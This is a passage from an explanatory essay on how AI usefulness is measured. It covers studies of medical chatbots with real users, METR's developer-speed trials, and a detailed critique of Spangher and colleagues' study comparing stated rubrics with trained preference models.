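A medical benchmark does not measure these losses because its questions already contain the relevant facts. A patient has to decide which symptoms to mention, and that takes some of the medical judgment he is asking the chatbot for. He then has to recognize the right suggestion among several. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, so an automated test with simulated users would also have overestimated how well people do with the chatbot.

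The three models are old, and a current one may ask better questions. The participants were also deciding what to do about imaginary illnesses, and people in pain might describe their symptoms more carefully or less carefully. Newer studies have looked at parts of the problem without repeating this study.

Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, compared two chatbots built on the same language model. One followed a structured process to prepare patients for an appointment, gathering their medical context, telling them what to expect and drawing up a prioritized list of questions for the doctor. The other had minimal instructions. In 866 conversations with 802 US adults, the structured chatbot did better in patients' reports and in ratings by clinicians who did not know which chatbot they were reading.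 Since the language model was the same, the difference must have come from how the chatbot conducted the conversation. Tan and colleagues collected assessments and impressions but left clinical outcomes to future work, so the study does not show whether the patients received better care.

Tests of a model alone remain useful for finding dangerous advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined 960 responses from ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, to variations on 60 written cases. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. For example, it advised people with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It handled stroke and severe allergic reactions correctly.

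Even these results depend on how the tester lets a model reply. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated the test with 17 new scenarios. Across five models, correct triage rose from 63.6% in the constrained format to 70.1% in one closer to how patients write. Neither study involved real users, so neither measured the losses that Bean and colleagues found.

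Even people with medical training may not benefit from using a model. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it.

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, however, tested 68 students, half of whom could use a language model. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. On a case of a rare blood vessel disease, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The students probably knew enough to describe a case properly and recognize a good suggestion, but not enough to think of a rare disease unaided. Goh's physicians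 had more experience and may have been more willing to trust their own diagnosis over the model's. Both explanations are guesses, but the two trials show that a strong model can help its users a great deal or leave them no better off.

### Developers who felt faster

The developers in METR's 2025 trial could easily see whether their code worked, but they were much worse at judging whether AI saved them time. The 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. When they used it, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

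Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut the time tasks took by 24%, so that a task needing 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes. After the trial, they believed it had cut the time by 20%, to 80 minutes. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, or 119 minutes, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

The developers' mistake is understandable because each did a task only once, either with AI or without it, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Time spent waiting for a model or correcting its code may also feel less like work than writing the code oneself. The developers had years of daily practice at programming but no feedback on whether AI saved them time, and such feedback is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition. METR could estimate the difference because it compared many tasks and assigned AI at random, so developers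 could not save it for the easy ones.

The result was specific to those developers and tools, and METR soon tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that developers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) objects to posts that cited the 18% figure as proof of a productivity boost, because METR thought the data too compromised for a reliable estimate.

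One problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some would not take part, and others held back tasks on which they expected AI to help. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't speed up the rest. AI would save her two hours out of ten, or 20%. If she keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the researchers measure no saving. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time between starting and finishing a task no longer measures how much of their time it took.

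METR thought that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it called its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase" (quoted in Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). Developers who feel faster today may well be right, so citing the 2025 trial's result against them would be a mistake. The trial still shows that feeling faster is weak evidence of being faster, and METR gave the same warning in 2026 about developers who reported very large gains.

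Counting code avoids the problem of perception, but the amount of code is only a proxy for the work done. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this figure Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, though others at METR disagreed. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and that the code is no more verbose. If agents write three lines where a person would have written one, the count triples without any increase in research.

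### What a measured outcome leaves out

The timings showed that the developers' impression of their speed was wrong, but they did not measure whether AI was worth using. A developer who refuses to work without AI may be saving a lot of time, or she may find the work less tiring, which is also a good reason to use AI but is not recorded in the timings. Her impression is much better evidence of whether she enjoys the work than of how much time she saves. Timings also do not measure quality, which is why METR asked maintainers to review code that had already passed its tests.

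Sometimes an expert's assessment is more informative than the outcome. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and proposed a service that would tell equipment sales representatives about upcoming park and water projects. Mollick, who evaluates business plans for a living, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced this one. He ended the project before the business started, partly because he feared it would take customers' money without giving them something good in return.

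If he had gone ahead, success or failure would have revealed little about the plan. The model put the chance of success at 20% to 40%, and good plans often fail for unforeseeable reasons. Only the results of many such businesses could show whether Mollick's opinion predicts which ones make money. His opinion of the plan was also no evidence that the model could run the company, and he doubted that it could do so without a few hours of human help each week.

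The hospital could collect all three kinds of evidence about its infection reports. Each quarter it could randomly choose which wards use a model, time the managers' work on every report, and ask those who used the model how much time they thought it had saved. The doctor could grade the reports without knowing which ones a model had drafted. Laboratory staff could then retest stored samples to check which explanations were right. If the doctor's grades were only weakly related to the retest results, the hospital would do better to train its metric on the retest results.

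## Measuring how much of a preference can be stated or checked

To train a metric, the hospital would need many reports with known verdicts or outcomes, whereas a rubric needs only someone to write it. Before paying for thousands of the doctor's verdicts, the hospital would want to know how much of her judgment a rubric could already reproduce. In October 2026 Spangher and colleagues published the largest attempt so far to measure this for real choices. They compared three ways of predicting which texts people had preferred:

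1. programs that test a text for named properties;
2. the same programs plus criteria stated in words, which a language model applies;
3. a "full model" trained directly on the texts and on the choices people made about them.

The articulability gap is how much better the full model predicts the choices than the programs and stated criteria do. The full model is also an automated metric, since it scores a story without anyone reading it. A large gap is therefore evidence that rubrics miss something and that another kind of metric can detect it.

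### Choices people had already made

The dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments. It covers 42 prediction tasks in seven domains: software, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humor. Only about 16 million of the judgments are individually recorded decisions, reviews or votes, and the rest come from totals such as likes.

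The study used records of real choices rather than ratings collected for the research. Some came from gatekeepers, such as the committees of the ICLR conference, who accept or reject whatever reaches them. Others came from curators, such as the editors of a news site's homepage, who pick a few items from a large pool. The rest came from crowds that voted, followed or cited. Spangher and colleagues preferred such records because people who know they are being studied tend to give judgments they can justify. But real votes also reflect things other than the text, such as how early someone posted it.

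### Finding the criteria

The criteria came from a collection of 53,413 that people had written in online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules, and from a language model. The model read texts along with their outcomes and proposed properties that might explain why the outcomes differed. It then read texts that the current criteria got wrong and proposed more.

The researchers turned each criterion into both a program and an instruction for an LLM judge, and rewrote the instructions until the judge applied them consistently. They kept the criteria that best predicted people's choices and fitted a model to combine the scores. For proposed changes to software, the most useful programs counted tests that went from failing to passing. A useful stated criterion was that the message explained what had changed and why. For stories, the stated criteria included "no stumbles read aloud;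 rhythm holds".

The full model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, which the researchers trained separately for each task. They tested it on texts it had not seen and kept related texts together in either the training set or the test set, so that it could not do well by recognizing a popular story prompt from training.

### Removing misleading cues

A full model can predict votes for the wrong reasons, as the pneumonia networks did when they recognized the hospital. Spangher and colleagues looked for such cues in three ways:

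1. They scrambled the words of a text and scored it again. If a criterion called "pacing" still predicts votes on scrambled stories, it is not measuring pacing.
2. They compared texts that shared a suspected cue, such as jokes from the same period. A criterion that stops predicting votes within each period was only tracking the date.
3. They asked a language model whether the remaining criteria measured the quality of the work or the circumstances in which it appeared.

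To check the procedure, they added a meaningless footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones. The procedure flagged the mark even when a criterion described it as a matter of craft ("typographic closure after the punchline").

When they found a misleading cue, they deleted it from the texts, compared only texts that shared it, or subtracted its estimated effect from the model's score. On story votes, subtracting the effects of 70 cues lowered the full model's AUC from 0.792 to 0.737. On acceptance at ICLR, subtraction lowered it from 0.777 to 0.654, below the 0.668 that the stated criteria achieved. The corrected full model still beat the criteria on only three of 13 tasks: story votes, paper citations and, barely, whether a US agency agreed with a public comment.

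This correction is harsh because it also removes real quality that accompanies a cue. For example, long stories may get more votes partly because they are better. Another test on the story votes added the misleading cues to the criteria, and the full model still raised the AUC by 0.099. So the gap on stories looks real, but the corrected scores cannot confirm a gap on most of the other tasks.

### Criteria that nobody found

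A gap could also mean that the search missed some good criteria. The researchers estimated how much those might be worth with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If most of the animals in the latest trap belong to known species, few species probably remain. The bound is

value of undiscovered criteria ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

G is how much the search has raised the AUC, and μ is the share of proposals in the last round that were new. For story votes, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, so the bound is 0.015 × 0.367 / 0.633, or about 0.009. Adding this to the criteria's AUC of 0.665 gives 0.674, still far below 0.792.

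The formula assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first. Spangher and colleagues tested it by stopping past searches early and checking whether the later gains stayed within the bound. They report in the main text that the bound held at all 30 stopping points, but in their appendix it clearly holds at only 18. Most failures came early in a search, and from the third round onward the bound held in 13 of 16 cases. The reported results use the final rounds, where the bound is useful but not guaranteed to hold.

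On four tasks, the bound is so loose that undiscovered criteria could close the whole gap. The tasks are to predict which press releases news outlets pick up, which BBC articles people read most, which conference papers earn a spotlight or a talk, and which entries the staff of a comedy show choose. On the comedy task, a longer search raised the criteria's AUC from 0.529, barely better than guessing, to 0.703.

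### The articulated share

To compare tasks, Spangher and colleagues calculate what share of the full model's predictive success the programs and stated criteria can reproduce:

articulated share = (AUC of criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

The calculation subtracts 0.5 from each AUC because guessing already achieves that. For story votes, the share is (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57%. The other 43% is the articulability gap. Programs alone had an AUC of 0.609, which gives a share of 37%.

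The 57% figure is based on the full model's score before subtracting misleading cues. With the corrected score of 0.737, the share rises to 0.165 / 0.237, or about 70%. The true share could be lower, because the correction removes some real quality.

The share is measured relative to what the full model can predict, which may be much less than what people agree on. At ICLR, the average recommendation of a random half of a paper's reviewers predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the full model, though the reviewers had an advantage because their recommendations feed into the decision. A high share can also mean that the full model is weak. For a yearly list of the best very short fiction, stated criteria had an AUC of 0.605 and the full model 0.593, so neither predicted the editors' choices well.

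### Results by field and by kind of judge

According to Spangher and colleagues' summary, stated criteria and programs account for at least 85% of the predictable preference in software, mathematics, law and journalism, and for 61% to 85% in humor, fiction and peer review. Individual tasks vary more. The table uses uncorrected scores, with the share calculated from the formula above.

| Choice | Judge | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
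|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for stories | Crowd | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of papers | Crowd | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Papers accepted at ICLR | Gatekeeper | not given | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
| Papers picked for a spotlight or talk | Curator | 0.531 | 0.589 | 0.639 | 64% |
| Code merged on GitHub | Gatekeeper | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Votes for mathematics answers | Crowd | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
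| Votes for jokes | Crowd | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Public comments that an agency answered | Gatekeeper | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Articles placed on a news homepage | Curator | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |

Programs missed much of what people preferred even in mathematics and software, where developers often use executable checks as rewards. On a mathematics question site, programs that checked correctness barely predicted which answer the asker would accept (an AUC of at most 0.55). A correct answer may not help an asker who cannot follow it.

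Humor surprised the researchers, who had expected it to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. One of the two best criteria for jokes was misdirection followed by a reveal, which a comedy teacher might name. The other was how shareable the joke is, which is close to asking the judge to guess the votes. A person would probably find that criterion hard to apply, but the language model judge may do better because it has read so much of what people share online. So part of the 85% may come from the judge's own unstated knowledge of what people find funny.

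Curators' choices were the easiest to state and crowds' choices the hardest. The median gap in AUC was 0.022 for curators, 0.044 for gatekeepers and 0.047 for crowds. Curators often have to explain their choices, so they may use criteria they can defend. However, their choices were also the hardest for any of the models to predict, which limits how large the gap can be.

The correlation of 0.46 between the gap and the number of people judging fits Collins's idea of collective knowledge, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from 28 tasks and, according to the appendix, mostly reflects the difference between crowds, gatekeepers and curators. A crowd of voters differs from an editor in many ways besides size, including that the voters are anonymous and don't have to explain their choices.

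### When the two models choose differently

An AUC does not show what happens when someone uses a metric to pick a winner. Spangher and colleagues therefore took sets of texts that had competed directly, such as stories written for the same prompt, and let each model name its favorite. They call the difference in success rates selection regret:

regret = share of sets where the full model picks a preferred text − share where the criteria do

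The full model's pick was a popular story in 72.8% of 523 sets of stories, and the criteria's pick was popular in 66.7%. The difference, called the regret, was 0.061. A random pick would have been popular 54.2% of the time. The two picks differed in 46% of the sets. Only the full model's pick was popular in 101 sets, and only the criteria's pick was popular in 69, so when just one of them was popular, the odds were about 1.5 to 1 that it was the full model's.

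The odds were 1.4 to 1 for accepted mathematics answers, 2.1 to 1 for papers accepted at ICLR and 4.4 to 1 for citations. The two figures for papers come from comparing all possible pairs, so they largely repeat the gap in AUC. The full model did better on 13 of 16 tasks, tied on two and lost on one. The loss was on votes for cartoon captions, where neither model was shown the cartoon.

A gain of six percentage points is modest for a website choosing which story to feature, but it matters more in training, where an algorithm applies the same preference to every output.

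### The test on generated text

Spangher and colleagues also asked whether choosing texts by stated criteria leads away from qualities that people like but cannot state, an effect they compare to Goodhart's law. They had three small language models write stories, jokes and answers under varied instructions, such as to write casually or in a literary style, and added texts written by people. They then ranked every set twice, once with the full model and once with the criteria.

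For one prompt, about a necromancer, the criteria and the full model ranked different pieces first. The top piece under the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with plenty of escalation and payoff. The full model's top piece was a first-person account with no dialogue but a distinctive voice. Each piece ranked around tenth out of 22 under the other method.

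On average, the text that the full model scored highest ranked above 71% of the texts by the criteria's scores, and the text that the criteria scored highest ranked above 69% by the full model's scores. The main text gives these figures as 0.7 and 0.6, which makes a difference of two percentage points look like ten. For mathematics answers, the second figure was slightly higher than the first.

The researchers trained no model in this test and did not ask people which of the generated texts they preferred, so the abstract's claim that articulating a preference "shifts it away from the tacit dimension" goes well beyond the evidence. They also acknowledge that if both scores were normally distributed, each favorite should rank equally high on the other score, regardless of which model had more knowledge. The small difference therefore does not show that the full model has better taste.

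Another result from the same test favors the criteria. In the largest group of story sets, about a quarter of the texts were human-written. The criteria selected one of these as the best 74% of the time, compared with 55% for the full model. If the human-written stories were generally better than those from the small language models, the criteria gave better results. The full model had learned to distinguish popular forum stories from unpopular ones, which may not have prepared it well to judge machine-written text.

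### What the gap might contain

Spangher and colleagues ruled out a number of explanations other than tacit knowledge and call what remains a gap. They do not claim to have shown that the gap is tacit knowledge, and several of their results suggest that it has more than one source.

**Posting time.** On the story forum, posting times predicted the votes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model did by reading the stories. Early stories have longer to collect votes. When the researchers compared only stories posted at similar points in a thread, the gap shrank by about 30%.

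Popularity is also not the same as quality. Even a full model that predicted citations perfectly would not necessarily know which papers were right.

**Disagreement between groups.** Part of the gap can come from combining communities that apply different standards. In one task, the models predicted which posts moderators would remove from four forums, including r/books and the horror forum r/nosleep. With one set of weights for all four, the criteria had an AUC of only 0.606, compared with 0.889 for the full model. When the researchers fitted the weights separately for each forum, the same criteria reached 0.837 on r/books and between 0.696 and 0.756 on the others. The criteria were adequate for much of the task, but different ones mattered in different forums. Likewise, a single rubric for ward managers and infection specialists might perform badly even if weighting it separately for each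 group would work. Separate weights did not help on eight other tasks divided into subfields, so this explains only some of the gaps.

Another possible explanation, suggested by the mathematics answers, is that the full model had learned to tell, case by case, when a hint is enough. Among popular answers that the full model rated well and the criteria rated badly, 60% gave a hint and left the rest to the person asking, compared with 20% of similar popular answers that both models rated well. But "gives only a hint" would make a poor criterion, because hints were no more popular than other answers overall. Sibley made the same point about regular metre in poetry.

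Adding descriptions like this one to the criteria reduced the gap on only 6 of 15 tasks, and by at most 0.025. Letting the criteria interact in more complicated ways made almost no difference either.

A further experiment on stories shows that words can carry more than the criteria did. A language model summarized each story in about 60 words, without knowing how many votes the story had received. The researchers then trained a model on the summaries and votes instead of the full stories. With all 76,867 training examples, it reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the stories themselves and 0.665 for the criteria. The summaries therefore preserved

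(0.771 − 0.665) / (0.802 − 0.665) = 0.106 / 0.137 = 77%

of the full model's advantage. In a smaller test, removing all evaluative language from the summaries barely changed the result.

So most of what the criteria missed about a story could be put into words, at least one story at a time. But nobody had written down which summaries readers would like, so the model still had to learn that from tens of thousands of votes. Feigenbaum's experts, with their thousands of special cases, were in a similar position. This result suggests that the gap comes more from a failure to compress many particular judgments into a short list than from anything that can't be put into words.

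The criteria or the judge may have been weak. No domain expert wrote a rubric for the study, and nobody built a program by hand. The criteria also did not draw on long interviews with experts, like those Forum AI conducts. An experienced fiction editor might produce criteria that the search missed, particularly after reading hundreds of the stories.

Improving the judge helped only modestly. On two question-and-answer tasks, combining the scores of seven different judges added about 0.005 to the AUC. On ICLR papers, tailoring the instructions to the judge added about 0.05, but the result was still 0.08 below the full model's.

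Asking the judge a single broad question sometimes worked far better than using the whole list of criteria. When asked directly whether a paper would be highly cited, the judge had an AUC of 0.835, compared with 0.724 for the criteria. On stories, the single question did worse than the criteria. The citation result shows that an LLM judge without a rubric can use knowledge that a rubric leaves out, though the judge may have remembered some famous papers. It does not show that anyone can put the judgment into words, because a bare "yes" states no criteria.

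The full model's advantage can also shrink as tastes change. When it was trained only on jokes posted up to 2018, it lost 0.042 of AUC on jokes from the next two years, while the criteria were hardly affected. Its lead over them fell from 0.060 to 0.007. The full model stayed accurate on later ICLR papers and BBC articles. Where tastes change quickly, a hospital or website that relies on a trained model may have to keep collecting new verdicts, while a rubric that is less accurate today might last longer.

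The size of the gap will also change with the technology. On stories, the full model was still improving as the researchers added data, and further improvement would widen the gap. Better searches for criteria would narrow it. The 57% comes from one small model, one search and one forum.

### Using the measurement

Spangher and colleagues recommend measuring the gap before choosing how to train or evaluate a model. Instructions and rubrics are probably enough when the gap is small, but when it is large, Spangher and colleagues advise more caution and, for some tasks, leaving the decision to people.

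The hospital could try this with past reports that the doctor has accepted or rejected. Suppose a rubric predicts her verdicts with an AUC of 0.74 and a trained model reaches 0.80. The articulated share is then 0.24 / 0.30 = 80%. Like overall agreement, the share can be high even when the rubric fails on rare reports, such as those that overlook a change of laboratory test, so the hospital would still have to read the reports on which the rubric and the model disagree. For some of them, the doctor might be able to explain what the rubric lacks, and her explanation could become a new criterion.

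Spangher and colleagues speculate that AI may never surpass people at writing fiction, because part of a story's meaning depends on an understanding that writer and reader share without stating it. Experiments with model-written fiction give some reason to doubt this.

### Imitating authors from instructions and from examples

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty and colleagues compared passages by expert human writers with AI passages that imitated established authors. Readers chose one passage from each pair without knowing which was written by AI. Twenty-eight of the readers had trained as writers in leading American graduate programs, and the others were college-educated general readers.

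The trained writers strongly preferred the human passages to AI passages from models that received only a prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (continued its training) on the complete works of one author at a time, which reversed this preference. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and numbers above 1 mean a preference for the AI.

| Readers | Faithfulness to the author's style | Quality of the writing |
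|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 8.16 | 1.87 |
| General readers | 16.65 | 5.42 |

Trained writers preferred the AI's writing much more strongly on style than on quality. Its advantage in style is not very surprising, since the model had been given everything the author wrote. The result on quality is more surprising, though it comes from a small group of expert readers.

Fine-tuning on examples taught the model something that the prompts did not convey. This matches the result on story votes, where a model trained on examples did better than stated criteria. Spangher and colleagues tested whether a model can predict readers' preferences, but had no readers judge its choices among new texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues did have people judge new writing, but did not test whether any metric could have predicted their verdicts.

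The comparison only partly separates words from examples. A prompt can contain sample passages as well as instructions, and even a long prompt usually holds far less text than an author's complete works. Fine-tuning also changes the model, while prompting does not, so a prompted model might interpret an instruction correctly and still be unable to carry it out.

Some of what fine-tuning improved was easy to name. Automated detectors flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The analysis suggests that readers disliked the prompted passages partly for recognizable habits, such as frequent clichés, and that fine-tuning removed these. It is easy to write "avoid clichés" in a rubric, but knowing which phrases have become clichés, and what this author would have written instead, takes wide reading. The fine-tuned model got some of that knowledge from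 the books.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers and adds interviews with writers who had just learned that they preferred AI passages. Many of them said the value of writing lies in the writer's process and intentions instead of in the finished prose. This position is coherent, since people also value a letter differently once they learn who wrote it, though the writers may have been defending their profession. If a reader cares about process and intentions, a metric given only the text lacks the information it needs, whether it learned from criteria or from examples.
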